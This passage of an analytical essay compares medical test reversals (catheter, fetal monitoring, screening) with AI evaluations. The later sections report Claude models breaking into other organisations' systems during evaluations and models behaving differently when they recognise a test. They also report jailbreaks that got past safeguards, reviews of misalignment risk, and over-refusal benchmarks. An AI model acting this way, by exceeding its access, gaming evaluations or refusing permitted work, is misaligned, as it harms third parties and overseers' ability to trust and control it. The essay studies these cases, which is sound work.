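Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* but counted only randomised trials. When a trial of an established practice had a negative result, they looked for a systematic review of it and dropped the case if the review contradicted the trial, which removed 19 of 415 candidates. A similar survey of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, removed 4 of 68.

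| Survey | Years | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal | 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed only nine of their 396 reversals as screening tests and six as diagnostic instruments, together about 4%. The true share may be higher, because their list also includes the catheter in heart failure and has a separate category for devices. Researchers run far fewer trials of tests than of drugs, so the low share does not mean that tests usually succeed. A reversed screening test can also affect more people than a reversed treatment. UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion*, an article about a book on reversals, points out that an ineffective screening test can turn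 millions of healthy people into patients.

The surveys cannot show what share of all medical practice is useless. The neurologist Steven Novella argues on Science-Based Medicine that researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and that leading journals may prefer to publish surprising failures. Both would raise the share of reversals in the surveys. Novella considers 9% a more reasonable figure, citing a study of 408 randomised trials relevant to primary care. But that study measured how often later research contradicted a trial, so it covers only findings already backed by a trial. If anything, its low figure supports running trials before adopting a practice.

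The surveys also define failure broadly. When the journal's reviewers asked whether some of the "established" practices had ever been widely used, Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that use might range from slight to nearly universal. They did not assess the quality of the trials. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the reversals; for the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. *How to think about medical reversals* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, is sympathetic to the survey's aims but raises concerns about drawing such judgements from published results.

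In a British trial of 160,921 women, breast cancer deaths were 17% lower with mammography from the age of 40, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. The survey counts mammography from 40 as a reversal because of this trial. However, the result is inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to abandon a test because of it alone.

### What happened to the catheter

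According to Marik, doctors in the United States used the pulmonary artery catheter in 20% to 40% of seriously ill hospital patients in the 1980s. Hospital records show that use peaked at 5.6 catheterisations per 1,000 admissions between 1993 and 1996 and fell to 1.99 by 2004. *Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* (Fukano, Iizuka and colleagues, 2023) cites another study in which use fell by 67.8% between 1999 and 2013.

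If the hospital records are right, much of the decline came before the large trials. The first two were published in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had already fallen by almost two-thirds. Marik links the decline to the 1996 study that associated the catheter with more deaths. That warning of harm may have influenced doctors more than the later proof that the catheter had no benefit. But Perry and colleagues place the peak in 2001, at 1.2 million devices, which would mean the 1996 study contributed less to the decline.

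Doctors cut back on the pulmonary artery catheter more for some patients than for others. SCCM's *Pulmonary Artery Catheters in ICU Patients* (2013) reports that most of the decline was in non-surgical units. In Japanese intensive care units between 2018 and 2020, 94% of patients with a catheter had cardiovascular disease. Doctors used one in 63.6% of patients after open-heart surgery and 46.6% of those in cardiogenic shock.

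This pattern is partly reasonable. The large trials mostly excluded patients having heart surgery or in cardiogenic shock, so doctors kept using the catheter where the evidence against it was weakest. Its growing use in heart failure is harder to explain. The ESCAPE trial found no benefit in these patients, but ACEP Now's *Pulmonary artery catheterization increased despite negative findings* reports that American doctors later used the catheter more often in heart failure. They may have used it for sicker patients than those in the trial.

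Local habit also plays a part. Among the Japanese hospitals, the share of intensive care patients with a catheter ranged from 0% to 60.3%. Hospitals with more heart patients would probably use more catheters, but Perry and colleagues cite surveys in which catheter use in heart surgery depended more on the region and the hospital than on the patient.

### Why the fetal monitor lasted

Doctors who stopped using the catheter had other ways to get similar information. Ultrasound of the heart and newer blood-flow monitors could estimate cardiac output less invasively, and their makers were promoting them as catheter use declined. These devices had not necessarily improved patients' health either, but they let doctors stop using the catheter without feeling that they lacked the information to guide treatment.

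Hospitals would need more staff to give up the fetal monitor. Without it, a midwife or nurse has to keep returning to the bedside to listen to the fetal heartbeat, whereas one person can watch several monitor traces from a desk. Giving up the catheter, by contrast, saved hospitals work.

The two devices also differ in who decides to use them. An intensive care doctor chooses whether to insert a catheter in each patient, and each insertion carries a visible risk. Fetal monitoring is a hospital routine that starts unless someone objects, and an obstetrician who wanted to stop using it would need the agreement of colleagues, nurses and managers. A central body that runs a screening programme can end it with one decision, as Japan did with infant screening for neuroblastoma.

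Payment only partly explains why these tests stay in use. Perry and colleagues estimated that American catheter use at its peak cost more than $1.98 billion a year, or about $1,650 per catheter. Catheter use fell despite that income. The fetal monitor has stayed in use even though it brings hospitals little extra money by comparison, since they usually charge for the birth as a whole.

The catheter and the monitor differ in all these ways at once, so these few cases cannot show how much each difference matters. Comparing the catheter's different uses is more informative because the device is the same. This comparison suggests that direct trial evidence matters, but that heart specialists can keep a test in use even when that evidence is against it.

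### What keeps doctors and patients attached to a test

A test that spreads before anyone has run a trial is hard to withdraw, because doctors have learned to rely on it and hospitals have bought the equipment. Other medical practices also commonly spread this way. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rested on the highest grade of evidence, and 48% on the lowest. In a survey of cancer journals cited by Science-Based Medicine, reversed practices had been in use for a median of nine years, and one for 50. By then, many doctors have never worked without the practice, and some refuse to withhold it from a control group, as happened in the early catheter trial.

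The more harmless disease a screening programme finds, the more people there are to defend it, because they believe it saved them or their child. The German neuroblastoma programme probably overdiagnosed most of the children whose tumours it found, but their parents had good reason to believe that the test had saved their child.

Doctors also see cases where a test seems to have saved a patient. Nearly all babies with an abnormal heart trace during labour are free of cerebral palsy, so when the trace prompts an emergency caesarean, the monitor almost always appears to have helped, even if the operation prevented nothing.

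**Confidence in one's own skill.** The catheter often seemed useful at the bedside, giving new information or appearing to change treatment in 30% to 62% of cases in surveys cited by Marik. Doctors also believed that they used the catheter well themselves, though they admitted that other doctors understood it poorly. A doctor who believes this can accept a negative trial but think its result applies only to other doctors.

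**Specialists' interests.** Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that defenders of an entrenched practice may distort the evidence about it. Their interest need not be financial. Perry and colleagues suggest that cardiac anaesthetists value the catheter partly because using it helps them train new staff and maintain their own skills.

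Companies have little reason to pay for trials that could end sales of an established product. Industry was the sole funder of 9% of the reversal studies that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, while it funded 35% to 49% of registered trials in a similar period. This is weak evidence that companies are reluctant to fund such trials, because they concentrate on new products anyway.

Fear of lawsuits can keep a test in use. A fetal heart trace is a permanent record that a lawyer can show a jury years later. A doctor who ignored an abnormal trace may look negligent, and one who never recorded a trace has less evidence to offer in defence. Hindsight makes this worse. In one experiment, experts judged the same care more harshly after learning of a bad outcome. But American intensive care doctors also face lawsuits, and they largely stopped using pulmonary artery catheters. The threat probably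 matters most when a test is so routine that omitting it looks careless.

Medical journal articles can continue to cite refuted claims. *Medicine is quick to adopt practices* (2017), a blog post, describes a 2007 *JAMA* study by Tatsioni, Ioannidis and colleagues as showing that much of the medical community took ten years to stop citing popular practices after research had refuted them. The study examined citations of treatments such as vitamin E rather than the use of tests, but it suggests that a doctor who reads only one specialty's literature may not learn of a reversal for years.

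### Attempts to speed de-adoption

Guidelines are usually the first step in reducing a test's use, but they may change little on their own. Several advise against routine use of the pulmonary artery catheter in low-risk heart surgery, yet all three Australian hospitals in the PUMA pilot trial had used it in more than 80% of heart operations during the previous year.

The Choosing Wisely campaign, which began in the United States and spread to other countries, asked medical specialties to list five expensive tests or treatments that evidence had shown to have no benefit. Specialists may trust a list written by their colleagues more than one from an insurer. But a specialty can leave out the practices it most wants to keep. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that the lists often include only practices on which there is already wide agreement, and one of their reviewers thought the lists received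 more attention than their evidence justified. Early studies of insurance claims found only small changes in the use of most listed services.

Dropping low-value services could save a lot of money. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite an estimate that 26 such services cost Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, between $1.9 billion and $8.5 billion in 2008–2009. At least a quarter of the people Medicare covers received one or more of them.

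Hospitals can also use audit and feedback, in which they measure each doctor's practice and show the doctor how it compares with that of colleagues or with a guideline. In randomised trials, this has typically changed practice by a few percentage points, which is worthwhile for a common test but far too little to end a routine such as fetal monitoring. Feedback is also aimed at individual choices, and an obstetrician on a busy ward may not have enough staff to do without the monitor.

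Regulators and insurers have more power. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for metastatic breast cancer in 2011, after trials found that the drug did not lengthen survival. The ROCA ovarian cancer test disappeared from the market after the agency issued a warning. Regulators and insurers can act more easily against a product with a single purpose. A regulator could hardly withdraw the pulmonary artery catheter, which doctors still need to diagnose high blood pressure in the lungs, and an insurer cannot easily refuse to pay for a fetal monitor when the price of a birth includes it.

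Taking part in a trial can weaken doctors' habit of using a test. Doctors at the three Australian hospitals kept only three of 206 eligible patients out of PUMA. If a larger trial found no benefit, hospitals might stop using the catheter in heart surgery, as they did in other kinds of care, but its return in heart failure suggests that some might not.

It would be easier to keep an unhelpful test out of use than to withdraw it later. Before a test is adopted, doctors have not formed a habit of using it, and they have less reason to think that a trial's control group is missing out. In an interview with Ipaktchian (2012), the medical researcher John Ioannidis called for stricter standards for approving devices as well as drugs.

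### The risk of stopping too early

Abandoning a test that works also leads to deaths, and a negative trial can be wrong or too small to detect a benefit. Two surveys checked their candidate reversals against systematic reviews, which contradicted about 5% of them and left many others unconfirmed. Since 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40, although the 2019 survey lists such screening as a reversal. Novella adds that the ideal number of reversals is above zero, because a system that never adopted an ineffective practice would also withhold useful ones while it waited for proof.

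A trial's result may also stop applying when the test or treatment changes. Screening with chest X-rays failed to reduce lung cancer deaths, but CT screening, which also aims to find the disease early, later succeeded. Advice on PSA testing has shifted partly because MRI and active surveillance may reduce its harms. The pulmonary artery catheter could also be useful in cardiogenic shock, where treatments now include mechanical pumps that support the heart. *Pulmonary artery catheter use and risk of in hospital death* (2023) describes growing use in these patients, although the randomised trial now under way has not yet produced results.

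These examples justify further trials more than continued routine use. While a trial runs, patients outside it can go without the test, and doctors can resume using it if the trial shows that it works. American doctors resumed using the catheter in heart failure within a few years, although no new trial had supported it. Doctors have not made a similar return to listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals since the trials of fetal monitoring.

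## Do AI evaluations lead to better decisions?

Hospitals adopted fetal heart monitoring before anyone had run a trial of it, and AI evaluations are spreading in much the same way. No published trial appears to have compared release decisions made with and without them. Most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own decisions and from outsiders who saw part of the same material.

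An AI evaluation can lead to a safer outcome through steps like those between a medical test and treatment. Evaluators test a model and report the result to a developer or an official, who may release the model, delay it, add safeguards or limit who can use it. Any precaution must then work and prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that evaluators may miss a capability or misunderstand its significance, and that a developer with other priorities may override an accurate result.

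### Can the tests rule out danger?

Researchers have studied the accuracy of evaluations much more than their effect on decisions, and they doubt that a clean result proves a model safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently than in ordinary use.

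Outside evaluators also have less information than the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often give these evaluators little time and limited access to the model. The paper proposes three standard levels of access, from questioning the model with almost no background information to examining its internal workings with full documentation.

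An evaluation that cannot rule out danger may still be accurate enough to guide a decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not the model has it, and prevent 50 units of expected harm if it does, so they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. The table compares two evaluations that each clear 90% of harmless models.

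| Sensitivity of the evaluation | Probability of danger after a clean result | Average gain per model from omitting safeguards after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.3% | −1.24 units |
| 95% | 1.4% | +0.23 units |

With the less sensitive evaluation, the developer should add the safeguards whatever the result, so the evaluation has no value for this decision. A developer who adds safeguards without waiting for a clear result may therefore be acting sensibly, like a doctor who treats every patient because the test misses too many cases. The more sensitive evaluation would let the developer omit the safeguards for about 73% of models.

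### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed this reasoning in May 2025. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Stronger protections were therefore required even when an evaluation was inconclusive.

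The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had determined that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could not yet decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, so it released the model with those protections as a precaution. The company planned to keep testing and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

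The release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly good evidence that evaluations can influence a decision. Anthropic introduced the models together but gave Opus 4 the stricter ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 only ASL-2, so it was not applying the same measures to every new model. However, Opus 4 was more powerful, and a cautious company might have treated the two differently without any tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also explains that Anthropic had started preparing the stricter protections in advance.

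*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later, more direct claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen worrying results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Amodei was defending the company's record against a critic and did not say what Anthropic would have done if the results had been reassuring.

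### Did the safeguards prevent harm?

The main ASL-3 safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic reported that the classifiers substantially reduced successful jailbreaks, or ways of getting round a model's safeguards, in tests before release. The classifiers also sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

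Fewer jailbreaks in testing are a surrogate outcome, like fewer late-stage cancers in a screening trial. Amodei said in his reply that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, which is closer to the real outcome. But nobody can tell whether the people involved would have succeeded with the model's help, or whether they later found the information elsewhere.

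Safeguards can also fail unnoticed after a company has decided to rely on them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company overlooked. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A pre-release evaluation could not have revealed a later lapse, so the usefulness of the whole sequence depends on checking the safeguards as well as the model.

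### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a more powerful model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company three days later to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version. In response, Anthropic disabled both versions for everyone.

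Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had worked with the company for thousands of hours in total to try to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned at release that narrower jailbreaks existed.

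According to Anthropic, the government issued the order because it had learned of one such narrow jailbreak. It consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The order gave no details, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

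If this account is right, discovering the jailbreak should have barely changed the government's estimate of the danger. Everyone already expected narrow jailbreaks, so finding one was likely whether or not the safeguards were good enough. And if other models could do the same work, withdrawing these two would have prevented little harm, even though the jailbreak was real.

But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence look weak, and the government has not published its own account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials had not disclosed the order, their reasons for it or its legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global (2026)). Without the government's evidence,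 outsiders cannot judge whether the order was a sensible reaction to new information.

The reasons for lifting the restrictions are only slightly clearer. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. It relaxed the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

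Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to gmagazine. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupted routine programming work more often. This sequence suggests that a test result helped restore access, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Bove also describes new commitments from Anthropic, including letting federal authorities test models before release, and these may have mattered more.

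An executive order signed earlier in June could eventually make such decisions easier to follow. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the order provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the resulting framework in August and declined to publish it. The framework may still guide officials, but nobody else can check whether they followed it or whether a different test result would have changed their decision.

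### What METR's reviews added

METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore change what a company publishes, which may help later readers judge the risk. Cases in which such a review changed a model's release are harder to find.

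*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

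If Anthropic's methods would have produced a rating of "low" whether or not a model was seriously misaligned, a decision-maker can learn almost nothing about misalignment from the rating. The models' limited capabilities still provide reassurance, but that reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

The review came out on 20 October, more than four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, one of the main models it covered, so it could influence only later releases. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

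In November METR published a second review, this time of the risk that AI would automate AI research. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this risk and reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. METR calculated from that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

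METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 from the threshold of 2. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance.

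When a result falls this close to a threshold, the decision depends mostly on how the rule treats uncertainty. Under the policy that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, a model required protection if the company could not show that it was well below the threshold. Anthropic has since changed its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) says that it updated its threshold for automated research after the previous report. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, objects that the policy's third version also dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be justified when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it makes it harder to predict how the company will respond to a given result.

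Most readers cannot check METR's conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily have settled the question.

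### What decision follows from a time horizon?

METR is best known for measuring the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

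Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR has acknowledged that the tasks are unrealistic. The older tasks also became too easy, and The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos with them. These problems make individual figures unreliable, but the models have almost certainly improved greatly.

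A company could not decide whether to release a model from its horizon alone, even if the horizon were measured perfectly. A 27-hour horizon could be harmless in a closely supervised model but alarming in one that runs unsupervised inside the company that built it. To make the measure useful for decisions, a developer could require closer monitoring or an outside review before anyone in the company uses a model above a certain horizon. METR's figures could also support an argument that a model cannot yet carry out a long harmful project by itself. METR relied on this kind of argument in October, but evaluators can no longer make it once their tasks are too easy for a model.

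METR says its purpose is to inform the public, and people outside the AI companies do use its time horizons. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's trend as a reason to bet on the performance of AI agents. The measure was intended to warn about risk, but it may also increase that risk if it attracts investment that speeds up AI development.

### Can an evaluation be useful without changing a release?

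Defenders of evaluations can reply that release decisions are too narrow a test of their usefulness, because an evaluation may help a government prepare or give researchers a problem to work on even if the model is released on schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It was a pilot for assessing this kind of risk across companies, and no single release depended on it.

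The history of Claude Opus 4 gives some support to this reply. After evaluating Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not add ASL-3 protections to that model, but it recognised that its next models might need them and began to prepare. The protections were ready when Opus 4 came out. The pace of progress would have been a reason to prepare even without the evaluations, so they explain only part of the decision.

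Evaluations can also reveal problems nobody was looking for. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during evaluations. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. After a first search missed one of the cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

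The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident with Mythos 5 after deliberately giving it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the incidents as failures of the company's operational security and as evidence that its models are willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company changed some of its practices within a month. Anthropic therefore learned something valuable from the tests, but they harmed third parties, as an invasive medical test can harm a patient.

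The reply is persuasive when someone can identify what people did differently because of an evaluation, but much weaker if the evaluation only left readers better informed. Information can also harm people, as it may have harmed the patients whose backs hurt more after an X-ray.

### How researchers could test usefulness

A medical-style trial that counted serious incidents would be impossible. If one release in 100 led to a serious incident and evaluations halved that risk, researchers would need about 4,700 releases with evaluations and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Withholding evaluations from thousands of models would also be reckless. The alternatives are all proposals, and most test only part of the pathway from evaluation to outcome.

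Developers could start by stating in advance what they will do after each possible result. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes a release memorandum that gives the period the decision covers, the estimated likelihood that each group of users will obtain the capability with and without a release, and the conditions for reopening the decision. Such a memorandum would have helped in June 2026 by requiring the government to consider whether attackers could use another model.

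A release committee could also write down its provisional decision before it sees the evaluation results, then record whether they changed it, much as researchers recorded surgeons' decisions in the PET trial of lung cancer. One company would take years to collect enough cases. If results changed one of its first ten decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from less than 1% to about 45%. The record would also not show whether the new decisions were better.

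A randomised trial could test whether evaluations improve simulated decisions. Researchers could prepare case files on models whose dangerous capabilities they already know, perhaps because they trained some of the models to have them. Every assessor would get the same background information, but only a randomly chosen half would see the evaluation results. To detect a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 65%, the trial would need about 170 independent decisions in each group. The trial would have the same limitation as the study of computer-assisted fetal heart readings, because assessors may behave differently when money, competition and political pressure are involved.

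A linked-evidence model could then combine these findings with evidence about safeguards. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) partly does this, using a game-theoretic model of when a developer should release an AI system that can exploit software vulnerabilities. A panel of language models converts benchmark results into estimates of the system's abilities. The developer's costs, such as the cost of delay, cannot be observed directly, so the researchers try a range of values. The game-theoretic model can show which assumptions matter most, but it does not include measurements of how real developers respond to a benchmark or how many attacks a delay prevents.

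A simple calculation can show where to look for improvement. Suppose an evaluation detects 80% of dangerous models, readers correctly understand 90% of those results, developers act on 70% of the results that are understood, and the safeguards then prevent harm 60% of the time. The evaluation would lead to harm being avoided for 30% of dangerous models, the product of the four shares. Perfect detection would raise this to 38%, while safeguards that worked 90% of the time would raise it to 45%. All four starting shares are invented, and there is almost no published research for estimating how often readers understand results or developers act on them.

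## Can an AI evaluation flag a real capability that would never cause harm?

An evaluation can correctly detect a capability that would never have led to harm. This is the AI counterpart of overdiagnosis, and detecting such a capability prevents no harm. It differs from a false positive, in which evaluators report a capability that the model lacks. Better tests reduce false positives but not overdiagnosis, because the model really has the overdiagnosed capability.

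A real capability might do no harm because people who want to misuse the model lack equipment, materials or practical skill. The model may also give them no more help than a textbook or another model would. Existing defences, such as the checks that suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA, may stop them too. Evaluators who examine only the model cannot tell whether any of these conditions holds.

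In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A beginner who uses such a model in a laboratory might still fail. If the advice was good but the beginner could not carry it out, the capability was real but harmless when that person used it. If the advice was wrong, the high score was a false positive for the ability that matters.

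### Do high scores mean that models help beginners?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this question. It enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The tasks represented parts of the process of producing a virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

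Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

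Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

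AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices may have added little.

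The table adds three smaller studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). "Red team" means people who act as attackers.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% without AI |
| Pilot trial (2025) | 10 | Laboratory | Somewhat better, but too few people to be sure |
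| Anthropic (2025) | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate as without AI |
| Red-team trial (2024) | 15 teams | Red-team exercise | No significant difference |

The same list includes an uplift trial with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections. Anthropic's laboratory study does not show that the decision was mistaken, because a study of eight people could miss even a large effect.

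Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes more worrying results from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but this does not by itself show that they needed the model. In the 2025 trial, 55% of the internet group completed a cell culture task that the researchers had expected beginners to find difficult.

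### How long does a reassuring result last?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the 2025 trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had begun the practical work with the right materials and method, so a lack of practical skill explained fewer of the failures than it had first seemed to.

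Of those 29, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, part of the models' apparent ability to help unskilled people was a false positive, because the models had given bad advice. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

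A weak result for mid-2025 models therefore sets no upper limit on what newer ones can do. The internet group's result should stay useful longer, because it shows how well beginners do without AI. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed about it.

Evidence about practical skill may also stay relevant longer than evidence about any one model, but the need for skill is not a secure barrier to misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on this barrier, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

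Researchers can't easily repeat such a trial for each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it ran. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. This schedule would work only if developers could strengthen a model's safeguards after releasing it.

### What flagging too much costs

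If a developer restricts a capability that would have done no harm, the restriction mostly hinders legitimate users. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 tasks adapted from published biology research. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the refusal rate ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from automatic filters that acted before the model processed the request. With GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. Many of the tasks contained alarming words such as "pathogen", so refusal rates across biology as a whole are probably lower.

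One refusal can also stop a long project. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of projects will stop before they are finished.

A model that refuses more questions is not necessarily safer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 biology questions to 19 models, which refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. It scored how well each model separated riskier questions from harmless ones, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses at random scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six other models refused more questions.

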